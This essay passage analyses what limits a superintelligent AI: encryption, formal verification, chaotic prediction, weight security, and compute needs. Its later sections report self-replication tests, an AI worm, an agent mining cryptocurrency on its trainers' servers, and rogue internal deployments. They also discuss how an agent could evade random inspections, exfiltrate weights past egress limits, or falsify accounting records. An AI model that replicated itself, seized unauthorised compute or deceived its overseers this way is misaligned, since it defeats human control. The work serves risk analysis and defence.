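These replies refute the general claim that complexity keeps AI weak. They are much less effective against encryption, because cryptographers choose problems that defeat exactly these strategies. A good scheme makes nearly every randomly generated key hard to find, so an attacker can't count on the typical case being easier than the worst one. An approximately correct key does not decrypt the data, and a thousand times more hardware only lets an attacker search for keys about ten bits longer. The attacker's remaining option is to solve a different problem, such as stealing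 the key from one of the machines that use it. Complexity can therefore protect a particular file very well without usefully limiting what an AI system can do elsewhere.

### An open problem is not a limit

People can easily mistake the lack of a known fast method for proof that none exists. One example comes from linear programming, which means finding the best mix of quantities under fixed constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make from limited materials. Computers have solved such problems efficiently for decades, but nobody knew whether there was an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps did not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, calls this one of the two big open problems in the field. In November 2026 an OpenAI model found such a method.

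The Exponential Time Hypothesis had looked more like a limit. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for satisfiability with at most three variables per condition takes exponential time in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it for years, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated.

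The new methods are too slow to matter in practice. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its paper that the result has no consequence for solving real formulas, and that OpenAI was reasonably confident it broke no encryption. But IT-Administrator notes that researchers have since used the result to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. A theoretical result can thus weaken a barrier later, when other people build on it.

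Solving an open problem sometimes means proving a limit. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up a huge number of products. A table with 13 rows and columns has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. OpenAI also proved that the number of multiplications needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables grows as about *n*^2.25 and no slower, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). No future system, however intelligent, will find a method of the same kind that beats these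 limits.

The most famous open question of this type is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it. In June 2026, a post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the field, argued that there was a huge gap between AI's successes so far and problems this hard. Root.cz reports that by late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

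Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle whether encryption is safe. A proof that they differ would establish that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but a cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find. If P and NP were equal, the effect would depend on how fast the new methods were, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A polynomial-time method that found an *n*-bit key in *n*^20 steps would take 2^140 steps for a 128-bit key, which is worse than trying every key. A polynomial-time method that took *n*^5 steps would need only 2^35, which a machine doing a trillion steps a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second.

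### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Defenders can also prove mathematically that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. Testing can't do this in general, because it can miss the one input an attacker needs. Even a small function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, so testing them all at a trillion a second would take the same 10^19 years as searching for a 128-bit key.

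In formal verification, engineers prove that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof covers every permitted input, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms each logical step. If the specification forbids the program from reading memory outside its own area, the proof rules out that failure for all of those inputs, including any that a superintelligent attacker might choose.

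The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, an Australian team proved that about 8,700 lines of its code behave as their specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, which explains why most software has none. The core keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another, so verifying it can limit the damage even if the rest of the software is full of flaws.

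AI is making this work much cheaper. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Libraries are code that many programs share, so one proof can benefit many users. People don't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a sound checker rejects any faulty step. An unreliable or hostile model can therefore do useful defensive work, provided people control the specification and the checker.

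The proven properties are much narrower than "this library is secure". Some of the proofs, for instance, show that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, as long as the programs do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. This is useful because memory errors are a common source of serious flaws, but it doesn't show that the library checks passwords correctly or behaves safely with larger inputs.

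A specification can also be wrong. Suppose the company proves that its server sends the design only to the six named engineers, but the specification omits the nightly backup. An intruder could copy the backup without contradicting the proof. Mathematicians face a similar problem with proofs by AI. When OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the machine-checked version established a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker bound was still enough to disprove the hypothesis, but somebody had to compare the two statements to know that. As AI writes more proofs, reading the statements may become the slowest part of the work.

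Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let one program learn data belonging to another. The original proof of seL4 did not rule out such leaks because it described what the code computes but not how long the chip takes. Engineers can extend a proof to cover more of the machine, but they still have to assume something about the physical hardware.

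Encryption also depends on correct implementation. Before the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries where programmers had made mistakes implementing sound methods. Formal verification could remove many such mistakes, and would probably help most organisations more than longer keys would.

Neither encryption nor verification can establish who is using a key. The company's server treats anyone who presents an engineer's credentials as that engineer. At Hugging Face, agents found credentials that users had left in a public data set, and a proof about the login software would not have stopped anyone from using them. If a thief calls one of the six engineers and persuades them to reveal a password, the server will follow its specification and give the thief the design.

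## What more computing cannot predict

Some systems can't be predicted even with more computing, because tiny errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow into large errors about the future. People who expect a superintelligence to overcome every barrier often assume that enough computing would let it predict things like how an engineer would react to every possible sentence, and so what to say on the phone to get a password. However, an agent that can watch what happens and adjust often doesn't need such predictions.

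### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon develop in completely different ways. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an error the width of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces.

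A small error in such a system grows exponentially on average. If the error is *δ* at the start, it is about *δ*e^(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast horizon *T*, the time this takes, is therefore

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*),

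where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that errors double every two days, so that *λ* is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times better divide *δ* by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. To gain another 20 days, the forecaster needs measurements a thousand times better again.

More computing can reduce the errors that forecasters introduce themselves, such as rounding and crude approximations of the equations. It can also extract more from the measurements they have, but it can't supply information that those measurements lack. A thermometer that reads 15.0°C to the nearest tenth of a degree is consistent with any temperature from 14.95°C to 15.05°C. If those temperatures lead to different weather three weeks later, no calculation from that reading can determine which weather will come. Forecasters can run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly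 different starting states, and count how often each outcome occurs to estimate its probability. More computing improves these estimates, but the outcome remains uncertain.

The atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances grow faster than large ones, which is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect". If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each further one added half as much as the last, even perfect measurements would add only ten days in total.

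In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that day-to-day forecasts were useful for about ten days, and that making starting errors ten times smaller would add up to five more. In one test, they ran forecasts from almost identical starting states. By day 15, the forecasts differed about as much as randomly chosen days from the same season. The team concluded that no improvement is likely to extend day-to-day forecasts much beyond two weeks.

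### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this reasoning to AI. They are responding to an idea that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed in 1814. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. Their argument runs as follows:

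1. Every forecast starts with some uncertainty. Instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.
2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows exponentially until it overwhelms the forecast.
3. Better instruments and more computing delay that moment only a little.
4. Beyond some time, therefore, no intelligence can reliably predict in detail what the system will do.
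5. Any skill that depends on such predictions has a ceiling, which may be low.
6. Some things that people care about are chaotic, probably including parts of human behaviour.

The physics is sound for any system that is chaotic. It is harder to say how much of human life depends on detailed predictions of such systems. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable even when details are not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but London's average June rainfall is easy to look up. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also shift unpredictably.

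AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers where chaos limits prediction. The clearest case is weather, including hurricanes and droughts. The slow flow of rock that drives earthquakes probably takes at least 100,000 years to become unpredictable, but earthquakes are still hard to predict because scientists can't measure well what is happening inside a fault. Better instruments might therefore help a great deal. Markets may be partly chaotic, but they are also hard to predict because traders look for patterns and, by acting on them, make them disappear.

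Brains are the most important case for AI safety. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, and uncertainty about their behavior then grows in less than a second. Where a brain behaves this way, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original almost at once. This would defeat a thief who planned to simulate an engineer, try thousands of sentences on the simulation and use the one that worked. It also rules out stories in which an AI's single remark changes someone's tone of voice and starts a long, planned chain of events ending in disaster. Even a superintelligence that could infer as much from little evidence as Bostrom expects could not plan such a chain in advance.

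Much human behaviour is still predictable, as AI Impacts concedes. An engineer comes to work at about nine and answers messages from the boss, even if the activity of individual neurons can't be predicted. Fraudsters also deceive people every day without simulating anyone's brain. AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective human brainwashing to see how far manipulation can go, but did not do this itself. Chaos plausibly prevents precise, long-term control of a chosen person, but it does little to stop an agent from getting one employee in fifty to click on a link.

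Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals because nobody can predict far ahead in detail. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The Swedish data may also just show that chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma.

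### What AI has done for weather forecasts

Weather is a good test because it is chaotic and meteorologists measure the quality of their forecasts every day. Traditional models solve the equations of physics on supercomputers. AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather, and once trained they run thousands of times faster.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based model, began issuing regular AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, errors in the AI forecasts are 5 to 15% lower than in the physics-based ones for most variables out to 15 days. For rain and snow, this gives up to an extra day of warning. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found ECMWF's physics-based ensemble substantially better than its AI ensemble at every range tested. Statistical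 corrections removed much of the gap.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Google DeepMind's newest model, from September 2026, forecasts about six hours further ahead than its predecessor at the same quality. The predecessor was a little over a year old, so this is roughly twice the traditional rate of improvement of about one day per decade. The new model is larger, but it also has more information, including hourly satellite images and readings from thousands of weather stations. Starting a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours adds two to three hours of warning for rain.

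The advantage of AI weather models tends to shrink at longer ranges. In *Beyond the record* (2026), four AI ensembles forecasting record-breaking heat had 18 to 34% less error than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, on a standard measure, but only 2 to 10% less ten days ahead. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) found that most models forecasting the start of the Indian monsoon lost their advantage over historical averages at 16 to 30 days, though a few kept some skill for about three weeks.

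Broad conditions remain partly predictable for longer. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a forecast issued on 20 November 2025 that predicted a mid-December cold spell in the eastern United States, which ECMWF's physics-based model missed. In tests covering 2016 to 2024, the same general approach improved forecasts of extreme temperatures four weeks ahead across 85% of the globe, which suggests that this success was not just luck. Such a forecast can indicate that a week will probably be unusually cold, but it can't give the temperature on a particular day.

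AI has therefore extended the range of useful day-to-day weather forecasts by between a few hours and a day. That is valuable to a farmer or an electricity company, but some imagined plans would need detailed forecasts months ahead.

### Whether the two-week limit is real

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the theoretical limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each forecast, they adjusted the starting conditions to match the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, tuned to fit 32 days of weather, stayed useful for 27.5 days. They suggest that tiny disturbances may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz's argument implies.

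The starting conditions were tuned with hindsight. A chaotic model responds strongly to small changes, so someone who already knows the outcome may be able to find a small change that produces it, even if nobody could have predicted that outcome. The tuned conditions reduced the error of GraphCast's four-day forecasts by 62%, but reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, by only 21%. This suggests that much of the tuning compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time.

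AI models are also poorly suited to measuring the limit, because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect properly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent models. Errors spread to larger scales over time in all four, but the models didn't show the rapid early growth of small errors.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The researchers compared versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. That version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to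 accumulate. In a simple artificial system, the researchers could include every detail in the training data, and doing so again made the models more realistic but their forecasts worse.

AI models therefore seem to forecast well partly by ignoring details that would otherwise make their errors grow quickly. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the details have no effect in the end. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that no model design can substitute for information missing from the data.

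Claimed limits on prediction can be wrong. AI models now forecast the weather using about 40 years of records, although an earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of them. That estimate was based on the assumption that forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. The two-week limit on weather forecasting is better supported, but it relies on simulations, and nobody has proved it for the real atmosphere.

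### Steering without foresight

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent can act, not just predict. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, points out that people cope with weather largely by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A roof works in most weather, so its builder doesn't need a forecast. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, and a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that control usually works this way.

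*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would also have prevented what humans have already achieved. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from chaos that machines can't far surpass people. Heninger and Johnson don't draw that conclusion, and they accept that machines could greatly outperform humans at many tasks.

Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push grows into a large effect. Miyoshi and Sun (2022) demonstrated this in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, using a three-variable system that circles in one region and then switches unpredictably to another. Their controller took imperfect measurements about nine times per circuit and forecast about four circuits ahead. The controller nudged the system whenever a forecast showed a switch, and nudges of about 3% of the typical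 measurement error were enough to keep the system in the chosen region.

The controller still had to predict, but only a short way ahead and with regular new measurements. Random nudges didn't work, and forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits rarely succeeded. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) used a similar approach on a simulated fluid, with a controller that acted only when it predicted an extreme event was imminent.

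Neither experiment shows that anyone can steer a hurricane. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), there was no known published test of Miyoshi and Sun's method in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere as of October 2025.

### When steering fails

Steering works only if corrections arrive before errors have grown too large. If errors grow exponentially at a rate *λ*, and a correction takes effect a time *τ* after the measurement it is based on, an error of size *δ* will have grown to *δ*e^(*λτ*) by then. Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, showed that a standard method of controlling chaos must fail once *λτ* reaches 1. If errors double every two days, the method fails once the delay reaches about 2.9 days. Methods that also take earlier corrections into account can tolerate longer delays.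 Nobody can calculate *λ* for a company or a government, so the result is only a rough guide to human affairs.

An agent working on software usually gets feedback within seconds. It runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. A laboratory experiment may take weeks to return a result, and the agent can't adjust its approach until then.

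Influence over a chaotic system also fades when contact ends. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions daily. Isolating an agent can therefore end its control over a chaotic system it was already steering, as well as keep it from reaching new targets. Isolation does not help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as copying the file.

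An agent with only one attempt can't learn from its failure. If a single engineer can approve the download and will report any suspicious call, the agent has one chance to persuade that engineer. It could practise on employees of other companies first, but this helps only as far as the engineer resembles them. An agent that would accept any company's secrets can learn from each refusal before making the next call.

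Opponents who adapt are harder to steer than the weather. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that people who observe and respond faster than an agent does can undo its influence even if they are much less intelligent, unless the agent disables them first. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die, even a superintelligence will win only a third of the rounds on average.

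The company can use the same trick by inspecting its server at random. Suppose there is a 20% chance each day of an inspection that would expose an intruder. An agent that needs ten days inside would escape detection only about 11% of the time, however well it understood the security staff, unless it could read or alter the random choice. An agent that needed only 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run time on Zero Energy, would face at most one inspection and escape detection at least 80% of the time. If the 20% chance applied every hour instead of every day, the faster agent would escape less than 4% of the time.

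## What a system needs in order to run, copy itself and do research

An agent that needs ten days inside a company's network needs computing power for all ten days. Somebody has to supply chips with enough memory to hold the model, electricity to run them and money for both. The agent needs a copy of its weights on other machines to keep running after its owner switches it off. It needs far more hardware to improve itself through AI research than it does to run. Most of this friction is unplanned, but developers now deliberately add to it by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold their weights.

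### Fitting the weights into memory

To generate each token, the chips running a model have to read its weights from memory and calculate with them, so slow memory slows the model down. Developers therefore run large models on accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of calculation and come with very fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, compared with about 7 gigabytes a second for a good solid-state disk.

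A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte. An H100 accelerator holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and usually a few more to hold the text it is working on. If 13 H100s share the weights evenly, each reads its part in about 0.023 seconds, which allows roughly 40 tokens a second. A computer that fetched all the weights from one disk would take more than two minutes per token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount of data read, but the other weights must stay quickly accessible because the next token may need them.

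Those 13 accelerators draw about 9 kilowatts before cooling, as much as three electric kettles running continuously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 13 would cost roughly $780 to $1,250 a day. Engineers can cut the requirement to seven accelerators by rounding each weight to fit in half a byte, but this usually makes the model's output worse.

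### Getting the weights out

Developers often store weights more precisely, at two bytes each. A file of a trillion weights is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 18 days at 10 megabits a second, the upload speed of a slow home connection, but under half an hour at 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre. The file's size protects it only if the outgoing connection is slow, and a developer can deliberately limit that connection's speed.

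If a developer let the group of servers that runs a model send out only one gigabyte a day, copying out the 2-terabyte file would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be worth little. A thief who first rounded the weights to half a byte each would still need 500 days. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because a million tokens of text take up roughly 4 megabytes, so the servers could write 200 million tokens a day and stay within it. But a developer with a thousand such groups may send out a terabyte a day in total, so the limit fails if a thief can send data through many groups at once. It also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

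Anthropic introduced an early version of this control in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to its model weights. It aimed these protections mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers standard operations by the world's leading state hackers, and SL5 covers their top-priority operations. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary of the report that there are 38 meaningfully distinct ways to attack the weights.

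Because the levels depend on what attackers can do, a developer can fall to a lower level without changing its defenses. A network that kept out criminals in 2024 may not keep out criminals who can buy a break-in like GPT-6.2 Astra's for $168.

Progress towards the higher levels has been uneven. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that weights would increasingly stay inside data centres. The first revision of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. OpenAI was probably well short of that level in July, when its agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

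Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect ideas. A description of a better training method may fit in a few pages, which even a slow connection can send in a fraction of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this know-how. A thief would still need the computing power to train a model with it.

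### Tests of self-replication

An agent replicates itself if it installs a working copy of its model and supporting software on another machine without human help. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills this requires: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would score above 50%.

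AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. If the four stages were independent, a model that completed each one 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

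Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026 by telling agents to enter a server with a planted flaw and install a working copy of a model there. Open-weight models were to copy themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they were to copy Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. It was zero for GPT-5 and 33% for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one accelerator to run.

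The Claude models rarely failed because they couldn't break in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Later models did better mostly because they had improved at moving very large files and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine, ordinary tasks that had been a fairly strong barrier.

A copy can also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread in sequence from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. Copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts against their next target, so each would need about 12 attempts to average more than one new copy. At 30 to 60 minutes per attempt, that takes 6 to 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median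 of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, so these copies would multiply if they kept finding suitable targets.

The main doubt is whether agents could find suitable targets outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues expect the scarcity of reachable, vulnerable servers with accelerators to be the main bottleneck. The test servers had no defensive layers and exposed their own passwords, and the agents knew each server's address. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. That would be true at a law firm, but a copy of this model needs a server with accelerators, and large model files move every day on the networks that have them.

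A worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, can partly get around that scarcity. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that installs its model only on machines with accelerators. Those machines then do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and used three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Updates and partitions between parts of a network still block it.

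### Rented and stolen computing

An agent might rent a server instead of breaking into one, as Anthony Aguirre describes in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology. Once the agent runs on a cloud provider's machines, its developer can't switch it off. Providers usually require a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*, and the models tested on RepliBench had trouble with identity checks. A human accomplice with a bank account can meet these requirements for the agent in minutes.

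Rented chips are also useless without weights to run on them. An agent built on a closed model has three options. It can keep using the developer's service from the new machine, but the developer can close the account. It can try to steal its own weights, which means transferring terabytes of data past any limits the developer has set. Or it can install an open-weight model, as Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test, but that model would then do the work and is probably some months behind the agent in skill.

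Stealing computing power saves money but leaves traces. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) recounts how an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training began mining cryptocurrency on the team's servers. The unusual traffic set off security alerts, which the team at first took for an ordinary break-in. The agent was using accelerators it already had access to, which is much easier than taking over someone else's. If a thief took over 13 H100s, their owner would lose around $1,000 a day in rent, and owners of such expensive equipment tend to notice unauthorized use.

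Getting payment and hardware is therefore a real obstacle for an agent acting alone, but a small one for an agent with a human backer. For the largest models, getting access to the weights is harder than getting payment or hardware.

### Small models on ordinary machines

A smaller model is quicker to copy. A model with nine billion weights, each rounded to half a byte, takes up 4.5 gigabytes and can be sent over a 10-megabit-per-second connection in an hour.

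The Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether AI models could spread across cheap home devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A nine-billion-weight model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the much larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match that ability by the end of 2026.

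They estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. That gives defenders some time, but many cheap devices never receive security updates, and there is no single way to shut down all the copies.

An AI system may be able to survive without a data centre, but running on many small devices would limit what it can do. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that Anthropic's team ran one model across 15 television boxes, and that it worked slowly. A one-terabyte model would need 500 devices with two gigabytes free on each. If every token had to pass through all 500 in turn, with a 20-millisecond delay at each, the model would take ten seconds per token. Ten million tokens written one after another, a plausible amount for a long attack, would take more than three years. The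 network could work on many texts at once, so it would be better suited to sending fraudulent messages than to breaking into one well-defended company.

Small models keep gaining skills that only large ones used to have, so a home device will be able to run a more capable attacker next year than it can now.

### Staying on the owner's hardware

These obstacles lie outside the developer's own systems, which an agent may never need to leave. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Albeu takes from TechCrunch, thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. There the weights are already in memory, the developer pays for the electricity, and limits on outgoing data don't apply.

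The evaluator METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. Podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises its report as saying that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, in which they pursue their own goals inside a company.

A developer can in principle account for every hour of accelerator time, so a large unexplained use would stand out, but a small one might not. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 accelerators and its records are accurate to within 1%. Up to 1,000 accelerators could then be running something unknown, enough for 76 copies of the one-terabyte model. To notice a single copy, the developer would need records accurate to about one part in 8,000. Better accounting is cheap compared with the hardware, and the developer can cut the power once it finds a discrepancy. But an agent that gains control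 of the record-keeping system can falsify the records, so they need to be on machines it can't reach.

### Whether AI research has to wait for experiments

Improving an agent may take far more hardware than running it. Good's argument that machines would quickly make themselves smarter is mostly about thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, often by training models. If AI systems could do all the thinking, progress might speed up enormously, or a shortage of chips for testing ideas might hold it back.

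Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, firms that want to keep costs down increase their computing per researcher by *σ*%. A common formula for research effort *F*, with computing *K* and researchers *L* weighted equally, is

*F* = (½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

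With one unit of each input to start, multiplying the researchers by 100 raises research effort about 30-fold if *σ* is 2. If *σ* is 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double research effort, and no number of extra researchers can more than double it. Such a ceiling exists only when *σ* is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, algorithm quality, *A*, improves at a rate of *θA*^*φ* *F*^*λ*. Here *θ* is a constant, *φ* determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. They consider a case where AI can fully replace human researchers and the amount of hardware stays fixed, so better algorithms let more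 AI researchers run on the same chips. If *σ* is above 1, growth becomes explosive when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If *σ* is below 1, the fixed hardware limits *F*, and explosive growth requires *φ* greater than 1. They think this is unlikely, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Their answer depends on how they define the computing input. They estimate *σ* at 2.58 when they count raw computing, so thinking can largely replace computing. But they get −0.10 when they count the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

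Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and firms bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing and employees were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one full-sized experiment rose faster than salaries.

Neither estimate is secure, since both rest on only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

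The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a more intelligent system could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a model a thousandth of the size, it would need far fewer large runs, and nobody could infer this from past spending by human-led laboratories. Chaos doesn't limit these predictions the way it limits weather forecasts, but some behaviour might appear only in large models.

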